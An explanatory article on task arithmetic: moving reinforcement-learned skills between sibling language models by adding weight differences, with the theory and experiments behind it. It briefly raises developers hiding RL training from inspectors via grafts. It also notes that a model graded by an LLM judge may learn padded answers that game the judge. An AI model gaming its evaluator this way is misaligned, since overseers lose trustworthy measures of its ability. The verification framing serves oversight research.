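# Moving reinforcement-learned skills between language models by weight arithmetic, and what this means for verification

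## What a task vector is and how a skill is grafted

Task arithmetic edits neural networks by adding and subtracting their weights. Training changes a model's weights, so anyone with copies from before and after training can subtract the earlier weights from the later ones and add the difference to a different model. Researchers have used the technique to give chat behaviour to models in new languages and to combine several specialised networks in one. The narrower question here is whether a developer can run reinforcement learning on one language model and add the resulting weight change to another. If that works, the second model has skills from a training stage it never went through, and a model's abilities become less reliable evidence of how its developer trained it.

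### The stages of training

A language model is a function that takes in text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). Its weights are the numbers, usually billions, that determine what the function computes. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one point in training. A base model is the checkpoint at the end of pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text.

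Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. The developer collects example answers and trains the model to imitate them. Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no example answers because the model produces its own. Each answer is scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score, or reward, can come from a rule that compares the final answer with a known one, a program that runs test cases, or a second model trained on human preferences. The last method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

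Much of the work on reasoning uses an RL algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question, GRPO samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of four answers are right, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the answers get +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training then raises the probability of the first two and lowers that of the others. An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second network about the size of the model to estimate the expected reward, while GRPO uses the group average instead. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a GRPO run that started directly from a base model, with no SFT first. During the run, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

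Distillation is supervised training on the outputs of another model, often an RL-trained one. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek made a set of small reasoning models this way. It fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models on text from R1 (about 800,000 samples for the Qwen students) and ran no RL on the students. The students write out long chains of reasoning as an RL-trained model does, but a weight difference taken from one of them is the result of SFT on a teacher's text, however the teacher was trained.

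### Subtraction and addition

A task vector is the weights of a trained model minus the weights it started from, one number for each weight. A graft adds that vector, times a scaling factor, to another model and does no further training. With θ for the full set of a model's weights:

task vector: τ = θ(trained) − θ(start)

graft: θ(new) = θ(recipient) + α · τ

The two models in the subtraction are called the donor pair, and the model that receives the vector is called the recipient. Whoever does the graft chooses α, often setting it to 1. A toy network with three weights is enough to show the whole procedure.

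| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| RL-trained donor | 1.2 | 2.0 | −1.1 |
| Task vector (donor minus base) | 0.2 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Recipient | 1.1 | 1.7 | −1.0 |
| Recipient after the graft, α = 1 | 1.3 | 1.7 | −1.1 |

The recipient and the donor here both descend from the same base model. The recipient's own training (say, on medical text) raised its first weight by 0.1 and lowered its second by 0.3. The graft keeps those changes and adds the donor's. Setting α = 0.5 would add half the task vector, giving (1.2, 1.7, −1.05). Setting α = −1 would subtract the whole vector, giving (0.9, 1.7, −0.9).

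The arithmetic can always be done, but adding +0.2 and −0.1 may not have the same effect in the recipient as in the donor. That has to be tested, and the result depends on how much the two models have diverged since they were last identical.

Papers use different names for task vectors. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses "delta parameters", and *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) uses "diff vector" for a task vector that carries fine-tuning from one version of a model to another.

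The term "task vector" comes from Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues, who tested three operations in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). They found that adding the vectors of several tasks to one model could improve it on all of them. Subtracting a vector, which they called negation, could make a model forget a task without further fine-tuning. The third operation, analogy, applies to four tasks where A is to B as C is to D. Combining vectors from three of the tasks could improve performance on the fourth without using any of its training data. An RL graft has the same form, since the base model is to its RL-trained version as the sibling is to the desired model. But their vectors came from ordinary fine-tuning, so the results don't show whether an RL difference behaves the same way.

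### Four operations and what each one isolates

Papers that claim to move a skill by weight arithmetic use different calculations, and a good result means something different for each.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, subtracted LLaMA 2, an open-weight base model from Meta, from LLaMA-2-chat, and added the difference to a copy of LLaMA 2 that they had trained further on Chinese text. Meta had trained the chat model with SFT and then RLHF, so the chat vector is the sum of the changes from both. Separating them requires the checkpoint from between the two stages. Subtracting DeepSeek-R1's base model from the finished model would mix even more stages, because its developers ran SFT on a few thousand example conversations, then RL, then SFT on a mixture of reasoning and other data, and then RL again.

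Subtracting an SFT-trained model from an RL-trained one is an attempt to isolate the contribution of RL. *Reasoning Vectors* (Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem, 2025) used two versions of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, one trained with SFT on a set of school mathematics problems and the other with GRPO on the same problems. The hope is that whatever both versions learned from the problems cancels. Whether this works depends on where the RL run started. If it started from the SFT checkpoint, the difference is exactly the change that RL made. If both runs started separately from the base model, the difference is the RL change minus the SFT change. In the toy network, suppose SFT alone had moved the base model to (1.0, 2.1, −1.0). Subtracting that from the RL-trained donor gives (0.2, −0.1, −0.1). RL never changed the middle weight, so the −0.1 there is the SFT change with its sign reversed.

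*Reasoning Vectors* is ambiguous about whether its GRPO model was trained in parallel with the SFT model or on top of it. The formal set-up describes two counterparts trained on the same data, but the experimental section calls the GRPO model "further trained". *Knowledge is Not Enough* (2026) reads the pair as parallel branches and criticises the design for this. It instead proposes using the change that RL makes to an SFT model, and it reports that this change is nearly orthogonal to the change made by SFT, meaning that the two point in almost unrelated directions. If that also held for parallel branches, the SFT and RL changes would have little in common for the subtraction to cancel, and the result would mostly be the RL change plus the reverse of the SFT change.

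Interpolation between two whole models needs no starting checkpoint. It takes a weighted average, (1 − λ) times the recipient plus λ times the donor. The halfway point between the toy recipient and the toy donor is (1.15, 1.85, −1.05). Its middle weight is 0.15 higher than the recipient's, again even though RL didn't change that weight, because the donor's ancestor already differed from the recipient there. *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning* (2026) gives the general form. The gap between recipient and donor is the distance that existed before RL plus the update RL made, and interpolation moves the recipient by the same fraction of each. If a blend reasons better than its recipient, the gain may come from RL or from something else in the donor's earlier training.

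The last operation merges several specialists. A developer trains one copy of a model for mathematics, one for code and so on, then adds their task vectors, usually scaled, to the common starting point. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) defines model merging broadly, as combining the parameters of several networks into one model without additional training, and describes it as now mainstream in language-model development. Merging specialists shows whether one set of weights can hold several skills, and is not meant to isolate any one of them. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares RL specialists for different domains, all trained from one SFT model, and reports that RL changed about 30% of the weights examined, on average, with significant overlap between the domains.

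### Conflicting and redundant changes

*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways that overlapping changes interfere with each other. If a weight is very important for one specialist but hardly matters for the rest, averaging that specialist's change with their small, unimportant ones shrinks it. If training raised a weight in one specialist and lowered it in another, the two changes partly cancel.

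Their procedure, TIES, deals with both. It first trims each task vector, keeping the largest changes (the top 20% in the standard recipe) and resetting the rest to zero. It then elects a sign for each weight by adding up the remaining changes and taking the sign of the total. Finally, it averages only the changes that have the elected sign. If three specialists changed a weight by +0.3, +0.1 and −0.2, a plain average gives about +0.07. TIES elects the positive sign, drops the −0.2 and averages the other two to get +0.2.

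Across eleven task-specific models, Yadav and colleagues found that keeping only the top 20% of changes gave results comparable to keeping all of them. Merging models does lower performance. For T5-large, a language model from Google, the separately fine-tuned models averaged 88.8 on their own tasks. A single merged model averaged 59.6 when made by plain averaging, 73.3 when made by adding task vectors, and 76.9 when made with TIES. A graft usually involves a single vector, so no vote between vectors is needed. *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes such a case, which uses only trimming and addition.

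DARE, the method of Yu and colleagues, is cruder and removes more of the changes. It deletes each change with probability p and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). At p = 0.9, it deletes about nine changes in ten and multiplies the others by ten. This can work because the task vector's contribution to an output of a single layer is a sum of many small terms, each a weight change times an input. Random deletion leaves on average a fraction 1 − p of that sum, and the rescaling brings the average back to the full sum. Yu and colleagues could remove 90% of the changes from SFT models, and in some cases 99%, with little effect on performance.

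DARE fails when the weight changes are too large. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) typically changed weights by no more than 0.002, but after continued pre-training the differences reached about 0.03 and DARE stopped working. The experiments cover SFT, so they do not by themselves show that the weight differences from RL are equally redundant.

### What has to match

Zbeeb and colleagues list three conditions for a transfer. One is that the donor pair and the recipient have the same architecture, down to the shape of every block of weights, because the weights are subtracted and added one by one. Another is that they use the same tokenizer, the table that assigns a number to each token. A language model has a row of weights for each token, and if row 500 stands for "river" in one model and "tax" in another, the graft changes the wrong word's weights.

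The remaining condition is a common ancestor, which is easier to violate without noticing because two unrelated models can have identical shapes. A network's internal units have no natural order, so shuffling them along with their connections leaves the network's function unchanged. Song and Zheng point out that networks started from different random weights have unrelated orders, so the fortieth unit of one need not correspond to the fortieth unit of the other. The addition still runs, but it combines features that do not correspond. Models fine-tuned from one checkpoint keep the order they inherited. Song and Zheng rate this shared starting point as the most important factor in whether models can merge. Zbeeb and colleagues are less strict, saying that the models should "ideally" come from the same checkpoint family. Only experiments can settle how much separate training models from the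 same checkpoint can undergo before a graft fails.

A developer that keeps its own checkpoints can meet all three conditions without extra effort, since normal development produces sibling models from one base. The graft takes little compute. Zbeeb and colleagues describe one subtraction and one addition, which finish in seconds, and Yu and colleagues merged their models on CPUs. The RL run is the compute-intensive step and is still required, but it takes place on the donor.

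Suppose a developer declares a training recipe without RL, but the released weights include an RL difference grafted from a sibling model the developer never mentioned. What can an inspector with those weights still establish about the training behind them?

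## Why adding weight differences can work, and when it should fail

A neural network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so adding two weight changes does not necessarily add their effects. There are still reasons to expect a graft to work between models with a common ancestor, but none of them guarantees success when the task vector comes from RL and the recipient has had its own training.

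Most of the theory concerns merging several specialists, but it also applies to grafts because the recipient is the base plus a change. If θ₀ is the base, ρ is the change from the recipient's own training, and τ is the donor's task vector, then the grafted model is θ₀ + ρ + ατ. This is the same result as merging the two specialists with ρ at full strength and τ scaled by α.

### Low error on the line between two models

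Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, made two copies of a partly trained image classifier, finished training them with the data in different random orders, and measured the error of the blends in between. With E for the error and W₁ and W₂ for the two sets of weights, the condition they checked amounts to this:

E(λW₁ + (1 − λ)W₂) ≤ ½[E(W₁) + E(W₂)] + ε, for every λ from 0 to 1

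Two networks are linearly mode connected if the inequality holds with ε close to zero. In practice, Frankle and colleagues tested 30 evenly spaced blends and counted an increase of less than 2 percentage points as close enough to zero.

When the copies separated before any training, all but the smallest network failed the test, and their blends did no better than random guessing. Copies that separated later passed, as early as 3% of the way through training for ResNet-20, a small network, and 20% for the larger ResNet-50. Sibling language models separate only after pre-training is complete, so they are probably connected too. But after separating, the image classifiers kept training on the same data for the same task, which siblings usually don't.

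The inequality covers interpolation because every blend of donor and recipient lies on the line between them. It doesn't cover a graft, which lies off that line. Suppose a model has two weights, with the base at (0, 0), the donor at (1, 0) and the recipient at (0, 1). The graft with α = 1 is then at (1, 1). Let the error be zero wherever the two weights sum to 1 or less, and equal to the sum minus 1 elsewhere. The error is zero along the lines joining base, donor and recipient, but 1 at the graft. The halfway blend of donor and recipient, at (0.5, 0.5), is only half as far from the base as the graft is.

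The test is also hard to apply to a donor pair, because one of the two models lacks the skill. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) defines the barrier only for two networks with about the same loss. If the base gets 90% of problems wrong and the donor 10%, their average error is 50%, so the error along the line between them starts 40 points above that average even if it falls smoothly from base to donor. Connectivity between siblings is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't show that the difference between two of them will help a third.

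### The first-order argument

Take one number that the model computes for a given input, say the score of one candidate token, and call it f. The gradient ∇f lists how fast f responds to each weight. For a small weight change, the effect on f is roughly the change in each weight times its gradient, summed over all weights. For the donor and the recipient this gives:

f(θ₀ + τ) − f(θ₀) ≈ τ · ∇f(θ₀)

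f(θ₀ + ρ + τ) − f(θ₀ + ρ) ≈ τ · ∇f(θ₀ + ρ)

The first line gives the change that training made to the donor's output, and the second gives the change that the graft makes to the recipient's. If the gradients at the two starting points agree, the two changes match and the skill transfers. The gradients only need to agree along τ, because a weight that τ doesn't change contributes nothing to either sum.

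The difference between the gradients depends on the curvature of f. If H is the matrix of second derivatives at the base, the gradient changes by about Hρ between the base and the recipient, so the two effects differ by about ρᵀHτ. This second-order cross term measures how much the recipient's training interferes with the donor's. The other second-order terms contain only ρ or only τ, so they are already present in the recipient or the donor alone.

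For example, let f be the product of two weights that both start at 1. The donor's training raised the first weight by 0.2, which took f from 1 to 1.2. The recipient's training raised the second by 0.3, which took f from 1 to 1.3. Grafting the donor's change onto the recipient gives f = 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56, an increase of 0.26, compared with 0.2 in the donor. The extra 0.06 is the cross term, 0.2 × 0.3. If the recipient's training had instead taken the second weight to −1, the same graft would have lowered f by 0.2.

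The first-order picture is exact after a single epoch of standard gradient descent. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) shows that the task vector is then the negative gradient of the task's loss times a constant, so adding the vectors of several tasks has the same effect as a step of joint training on all of them. Further epochs introduce a second-order error, which has a proven bound for feed-forward networks. In the paper's vision experiments, the first epoch's gradient largely determined the direction and size of the whole task vector. These results give some support for using the first-order approximation for short training runs, but a bound for feed-forward networks does not cover a long RL run on a language model.

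The cross term also depends on the input, because H does. *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (2026) reports that the same merge can appear free of interference on some inputs and show it on others. A twenty-fold contrast in interference was visible with a chat template not used in training, but not with prompts in the training format. A graft that scores well on a benchmark in the training format may therefore still be damaged on other inputs.

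### Tangent space and weight disentanglement

In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) tested whether first-order effects are enough to explain task arithmetic. They fine-tuned CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text, separately on eight image-classification tasks and added the sum of the eight task vectors to the original model. They then added the same sum to a linear approximation of the model around its original weights (its tangent space), where the cross terms are zero by construction. Finally, they repeated the fine-tuning inside the linear approximation. The table gives average accuracy over the eight tasks for a smaller and a larger version of CLIP.

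| | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.4% | 64.4% |
| Ordinary task vectors, real network | 71.4% | 85.1% |
| Ordinary task vectors, linear approximation | 57.1% | 75.2% |
| Fine-tuned and merged in the linear approximation | 76.5% | 88.5% |

In the smaller model, the linear approximation reproduced 8.7 of the 23 points that the real network gained, so more than half the benefit came from effects that the first-order argument leaves out. The last row shows that linearity helps when the training itself is linear, but ordinary fine-tuning and ordinary RL are not linear.

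Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues concluded that task arithmetic needs a different property, which they named weight disentanglement. A model has it if its output splits into separate parts:

f(x; θ₀ + Σ αₜτₜ) = g₀(x) + Σ gₜ(x; αₜτₜ)

Each part gₜ depends on only one task vector and is zero for every input x outside that task, while g₀ covers the inputs outside all the tasks. The parts can be arbitrarily nonlinear. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured departures from this ideal for two tasks by counting how often adding one task's vector changed predictions on the other task's inputs. For CLIP, this error was small near the original weights and grew once both scaling factors exceeded 1, which is a reason to expect problems from grafts with a large α. Randomly initialised networks lacked this separation between tasks, so it must arise during pre-training.

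This is only a partial explanation. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is equivalent to saying that task arithmetic works on those tasks. The definition also doesn't explain how pre-training produces such a model.

Disentanglement is ideal for merging a digit classifier with a satellite-image classifier, where neither vector should change the model's outputs on the other's task, but it is not quite what a reasoning graft needs. Suppose a developer grafts reasoning learned on mathematics onto a medical model. If the two vectors were perfectly disentangled, with mathematics and medicine as the two tasks, the graft would not change any answer to a medical question. For the skill to carry over, τ has to act on the inputs that ρ also affects, much as it did in the donor. Good results from merging unrelated specialists are therefore weak evidence that a general skill will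 transfer.

### Swapped neurons and re-alignment

All of this assumes that a given weight does the same job in both models, which is false if their neurons are in different orders.

Suppose two networks, A and B, each have two positive inputs, a and b, and two hidden neurons. In A, the first neuron passes on a, the second passes on b, and the output adds them with weights 1 and 3. B has the same two neurons in the opposite order. Training then raises the output weight of A's first neuron from 1 to 2, so the task vector is +1 for that weight and 0 for all the others.

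| | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | a, weight 1 | b, weight 3 | a + 3b |
| Network B | b, weight 3 | a, weight 1 | a + 3b |
| A after training | a, weight 2 | b, weight 3 | 2a + 3b |
| B after a plain graft | b, weight 4 | a, weight 1 | a + 4b |
| B after a re-aligned graft | b, weight 3 | a, weight 2 | 2a + 3b |

The plain graft strengthens the response to b, which the donor's training did not change. Swapping the entries of the task vector before adding it fixes this. In general, a permutation matrix P can reorder a layer's neurons without changing the network's function if the layer's weights W are replaced by PW and the next layer's weights V by VPᵀ.

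The difficulty is finding the right permutation. A three-layer network with 512 neurons per layer has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ of them, according to Ainsworth and colleagues. One of their three methods looks for the permutation that makes one network's weights most similar to the other's, measured by the dot product. Solving this exactly is computationally intractable, so the method solves one layer at a time, holding the rest fixed, and repeats until nothing changes. This takes seconds to a few minutes. After re-alignment, they connected two independently trained ResNets with no barrier on CIFAR-10, a small image dataset, but a barrier remained on the larger ImageNet. They also constructed networks that no permutation can connect, and they point out that permutations are not the only symmetry. For instance, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights can leave the network's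 output unchanged, but a task vector from one version would have the wrong scale in the other.

Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues adapted the idea to transformers, the architecture of current language models, in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025). A transformer layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, and a permutation that mixes neurons from different heads changes what the layer computes. So their method first matches whole heads, using a measure that ignores the order of neurons within a head, and then matches the neurons inside each pair of heads. It applies the resulting permutation to the task vector and adds the vector to the new model, without data or training.

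The main test involved fine-tuning one version of CLIP on an image task and moving the task vector to a second version with the same architecture but different pre-training data. The figures are percentage-point differences from the second version's own accuracy, with α = 1.

| Task | Second model alone | Plain graft | Re-aligned graft |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 49.02% | −7.62 | +4.95 |
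| DTD (textures) | 47.50% | −0.15 | +0.21 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43.42% | −5.39 | +1.10 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 45.97% | −22.00 | +3.64 |

Re-alignment turned losses into gains on every task, but the gains were small. The fine-tuned donor scored above 95% on all of these tasks except DTD, so on EuroSAT the graft closed only about a tenth of the gap to the donor's accuracy. The gains on four text-classification tasks were also modest, from 2.5 to 6.5 points. Using ten labelled examples per class to set a separate scaling factor for each layer raised the gain on SVHN to 10.5 points, while the plain graft still lost 16.

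Other researchers have tried more flexible alignments. *Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment* (2025) allows rotations as well as permutations, and *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) formulates the problem so that the two models' layers can differ in size. If such methods improve, the common-ancestor requirement will become less strict. For now, a plain graft between separately pre-trained models will probably fail, and a re-aligned one will probably recover only part of the skill. Siblings from one checkpoint need re-alignment much less.

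### Near-orthogonal changes

Another argument for why grafts should work is based on the angle between task vectors. The cosine of this angle is the vectors' dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are orthogonal. In the three-weight network used earlier, the donor's change was (0.2, 0, −0.1) and the recipient's was (0.1, −0.3, 0), so their cosine is about 0.28. Task vectors from different tasks usually have a cosine much closer to zero, and Ilharco and colleagues suggested that this is why adding them causes so little interference.

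Xiong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Task Model Merging via Adaptive Weight Disentanglement*, give a derivation. They define the merging gap for task i as its loss with all the vectors added, minus its loss with only τᵢ added. To first order, the gap is the sum of λⱼ τⱼ · ∇Lᵢ(θ₀) over the other tasks j, where λⱼ is the scaling factor for task j and Lᵢ is the loss on task i. Computing that gradient requires the task's data. So they replace it with kᵢτᵢ, where kᵢ is a negative number, on the grounds that a task vector is an accumulation of steps down the gradient. The gap becomes

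kᵢ Σ λⱼ (τᵢ · τⱼ), summed over j ≠ i

and this is zero when the task vectors are orthogonal.

The derivation drops all second-order terms because the entries of a task vector are small. This removes the cross term, which sums over every pair of weights and can be large even if each entry is tiny. Orthogonality is also neutral in the formula rather than best, because kᵢ is negative, so a positive dot product makes the gap negative and the other task's vector lowers the loss.

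A theorem in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is consistent with this. It covers a one-layer, single-head transformer that learns simple two-way classifications. Let c be the correlation between two tasks, which is positive if learning one helps with the other. When the tasks are unrelated or aligned, the model θ₀ + τ₁ + λτ₂ provably does both if λ is at least 1 − c plus a small constant, so tasks with more in common need less of τ₂.

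Li and colleagues also trained models to tell odd digits from even ones, with colour as a clue to the answer. When the clue was the same in both datasets, the merged model scored 95.6% and 92.5% on the two tasks. When only one dataset had the clue, it scored 91.8% and 88.4%. When the clues were opposite, it scored only 79.5% and 62.5%, even at the best λ. The merged model has the same form as a graft, with τ₁ as the recipient's own training, so a graft should do badly if the recipient learned to respond to the same cue in the opposite way. A recipient trained to answer immediately and a donor trained to reason at length might be such a pair.

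The cosine is also a poor predictor. In *No Task Left Behind*, Marczak, Magistri and colleagues (2025) merged CLIP specialists and found no clear correlation between cosine and the share of each specialist's gain that survived. They then used singular value decomposition to split each layer's weight change into components ranked by strength, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction. The surviving gain correlated at 0.88 with how much of a task's change lay within the strongest output directions of the merged change. This correlation covers only a handful of image tasks, but it suggests that the strongest directions matter more than the overall angle.

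Two weight changes can have a cosine similarity of zero and still affect exactly the same connections. Suppose a layer has two connections. One training run raises both by 1, and another raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1. The dot product is 1 − 1 = 0, so the changes are orthogonal. Adding them raises the first connection by 2 and leaves the second at its original value, so the merged layer responds to an input that uses only the second connection as it did before either run. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) makes the same point in general terms. For merging to be optimal, the changes must be orthogonal after weighting by a matrix that depends on the task, and plain orthogonality is enough only if that matrix weights every direction equally.

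Overlap of this kind is common. Xia (2026), in *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging*, compared the 16 strongest input directions of eight CLIP task vectors and found an average overlap of 0.179, compared with about 0.02 expected by chance. Plain addition gave a merged model with 75.2% accuracy, and removing the part of each vector that lay in the other tasks' strongest directions raised this to 89.5%. But on RoBERTa-large, a language model with a similar overlap of 0.142, the same removal did worse than plain addition. Xia acknowledges that overlap alone cannot distinguish a conflict from a change that both tasks need.

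Even a shared change can cause problems, because addition counts it twice. *When Shared Knowledge Hurts* (2026) finds that the overlaps in the strongest directions are mostly positive, so merged models overshoot there. A recipient that has already learned part of a skill through SFT could overshoot in the same way after a full-strength graft, so a smaller α might work better.

For RL, the relevant overlaps are largely unknown. In *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, McClendon (2026) reports cosines of 0.06 to 0.10 between two agents trained by RL from the same model, but notes that he did not measure how much their strongest directions overlap. The same limitation applies to the near-orthogonality of SFT and RL changes reported in *Knowledge is Not Enough*. That near-orthogonality makes a successful graft plausible, but only testing the grafted model can show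 whether the skill survived.

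## Controlled experiments that isolate the reinforcement-learning step

An experimenter can test whether a skill learned by RL transfers between models by adding the weight difference between the checkpoints just before and just after the RL run to a sibling model, then comparing the result with the unmodified sibling on the same prompts. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 come close to this design, and they differ mainly in where the RL run started.

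### Subtracting an SFT model from a GRPO model

Zbeeb and colleagues built their donor pairs from public Qwen2.5 checkpoints with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. Each pair had an SFT model and a GRPO model, both trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They added the difference between the two models' weights at full strength (α = 1) to Qwen2.5-Instruct, Alibaba's instruction-following version. They tested the grafted model with and without the words "Think step by step" before each question. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

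| Benchmark and model size | Recipient alone | GRPO donor, with prompt | Graft | Graft, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 45.1 | 46.8 | 47.7 | 50.0 |
| GSM8K, 7B | 55.3 | 57.3 | 58.9 | 60.3 |
| HumanEval (programming), 1.5B | 54.9 | 51.8 | 57.1 | 59.2 |
| HumanEval, 7B | 76.8 | 76.2 | 79.3 | 80.5 |
| HumanEval+ (stricter tests), 1.5B | 51.2 | 49.3 | 51.7 | 54.3 |
| HumanEval+, 7B | 71.3 | 72.0 | 74.5 | 75.0 |
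| SciQ (science questions), 1.5B | 25.6 | 25.8 | 27.1 | 27.2 |
| SciQ, 7B | 39.6 | 37.0 | 38.1 | 41.3 |
| BigBenchHard (logic puzzles), 1.5B | 6.7 | 16.7 | 16.9 | 19.0 |
| BigBenchHard, 7B | 27.3 | 28.2 | 28.2 | 28.7 |

Grafting the vector alone improved nine of the ten results. The paper's headline gains are larger because they also include the effect of the prompt, and the recipient was never tested with the prompt alone. On GSM8K, the vector accounts for 2.6 of the reported 4.9 points in the smaller model and 3.6 of the 5.0 points in the larger one. The rest could come from the prompt.

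Subtracting the vector from the 1.5B recipient lowered its GSM8K score to 33.4%. This loss is more than twice the gain from adding the vector under the same prompt, although Zbeeb and colleagues describe the two effects as symmetric. The loss is also weak evidence that the vector carries reasoning, because a large enough change in almost any direction can damage a model. The scaling test is a little more informative. With the prompt, the graft scored highest with the full-strength vector, reaching 50.0% at α = 1, compared with 47.2% at α = 0.5 and 48.1% at α = 1.5.

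All of these results come from single runs. In the main table, two configurations of the 1.5B model score 45.1% and 50.0% on GSM8K. When the same paper tests altered versions of GSM8K, it reports 45.7% and 49.4% for those configurations on the original questions. Some of the smaller gains are not much larger than this unexplained variation. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a gain of 2.2 points is fewer than four problems. The consistent direction of the results is stronger evidence than any single result. The vector also raised scores by 2.6 to 3.7 points when the researchers made the GSM8K questions harder, added irrelevant digits and typos, or shuffled the sentences.

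A bigger problem is that the donor had little skill to transfer. Even with the prompt, the 1.5B donor scored 46.8% on GSM8K, only 1.7 points above the recipient without the prompt. On HumanEval, the donors scored below the recipients at both sizes, yet the grafted models scored above both. Something in the vector seems to have helped, but it's hard to describe it as a skill that the donor had and the recipient lacked.

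The recipient's baselines may be low because the scoring program could not read its answers. If so, a graft that made the answers more regular would raise the score without improving the reasoning. SciQ questions have four options, so 25.6% is about what random guessing would get, and Zbeeb and colleagues call 6.7% on BigBenchHard near-random. They do not compare their baselines with the scores Qwen published for the same models, which would be the obvious check on their test set-up. They do report in the appendix that outputs became more structured and more consistently formatted after the graft.

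There is also some confusion about the SFT model. The paper's description of the experiments defines the baseline as the Instruct model, but one table labels the 45.1% score as the SFT baseline. It can't be the SFT model from the donor pair, because adding the vector to that model gives the GRPO donor exactly:

θ(SFT) + [θ(GRPO) − θ(SFT)] = θ(GRPO)

If the label were correct, the graft would have scored 46.8% with the prompt, but it scored 50.0%. So the label is probably a mistake. If so, the paper reports no score for the SFT donor and doesn't measure how much GRPO improved on it.

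### Running RL after SFT and moving only the RL change

Pingzhi Tang, Yiding Wang and Muhan Zhang used a cleaner subtraction in *Knowledge is Not Enough*. They trained a model with SFT on a set of source documents, ran RL from that checkpoint, and kept only the change that RL made. The recipient is a sibling that had SFT on different documents:

v = θ(source, SFT then RL) − θ(source, SFT)

θ(new) = θ(target, SFT) + v

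Parametric Skill Transfer, or PaST, was designed to move the skill of using facts stored in the weights. After SFT on a document, a model may be able to continue the document's sentences but still fail to answer questions about it when it isn't in the prompt. RL on one set of documents might teach the model to recall facts in general, and the graft tests whether that ability works on facts that only the recipient has learned.

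The first test used SQuAD, a set of questions about short Wikipedia passages, with the passages hidden at test time. The RL stage trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, and GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer was right. The table gives accuracy after training on one, 200 or 2,067 passages.

| Method | 1 passage | 200 passages | 2,067 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on the passages | 32.7% | 32.7% | 29.0% |
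| SFT on passages and the model's own notes on them | 39.7% | 50.6% | 43.4% |
| The same SFT, plus the vector | 56.9% | 58.7% | 49.2% |
| SFT with notes written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 59.4% | 49.2% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 58.2% | 46.4% |

SEAL is an earlier method that trains a model to write better training data for itself. The graft beat it by 9.9 points with a single passage but by only half a point with 200. It is fairer to compare the grafted model with the recipient before the graft, and the vector raised the recipient's score by 17.2, 8.1 and 5.8 points.

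Better recall may explain only part of this improvement. The recipient came from a base model with no chat training, so RL on questions and answers may have taught it how to answer a question at all. GPT-4.1 also graded the final test, and was told to accept extra information as long as the answer included the right one and nothing contradicted it. A model rewarded by that judge could learn to write longer answers that cover more possibilities. In one printed example, the correct answer was the single word "Directives", and the grafted model wrote a long paragraph about EU law.

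The experiment on LooGLE, a benchmark of documents averaging over 21,000 tokens, is harder to explain this way. The starting model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the recipient's SFT had already included practice questions and answers. Accuracy still rose from 30.1% to 38.1%, averaged over three test runs. The vector was made from only ten source documents, none of them among the 50 test documents.

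Tang and colleagues extracted these vectors in two rounds. In the second round, they trained a fresh SFT model on new source documents, added the vector from the first round, continued with RL, and subtracted the fresh SFT model from the result. The final vector is the first RL change plus a second one learned on top of it. On SQuAD with a single passage, one round with 50 source documents gave 50.8%, one round with 100 gave 49.9%, and two rounds with 50 each gave 56.9%. With 200 passages, the second round did not improve accuracy. On LooGLE, they split ten source documents across different numbers of rounds, keeping the total number of RL steps fixed. Accuracy on ten test documents was 42.9% with one round, 44.6% with two, 45.3% with five and 42.1% with ten. Their explanation is that changing the documents discourages RL from relying on particular facts, but that a round with only one document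 gives too narrow a training signal.

They also compared the graft with other ways of using the same RL training, and with running RL directly on the target documents.

| Procedure, tested on the first ten LooGLE documents | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT on the target documents only | 32.9% |
| RL on source documents, then SFT on target documents | 30.3% |
| Vector added to the original model, then SFT on target documents | 36.5% |
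| SFT on target documents, then vector added | 44.6% |
| SFT on target documents, then 75 steps of RL on them | 44.0% |
| SFT on target documents, then 100 steps of RL on them | 46.2% |

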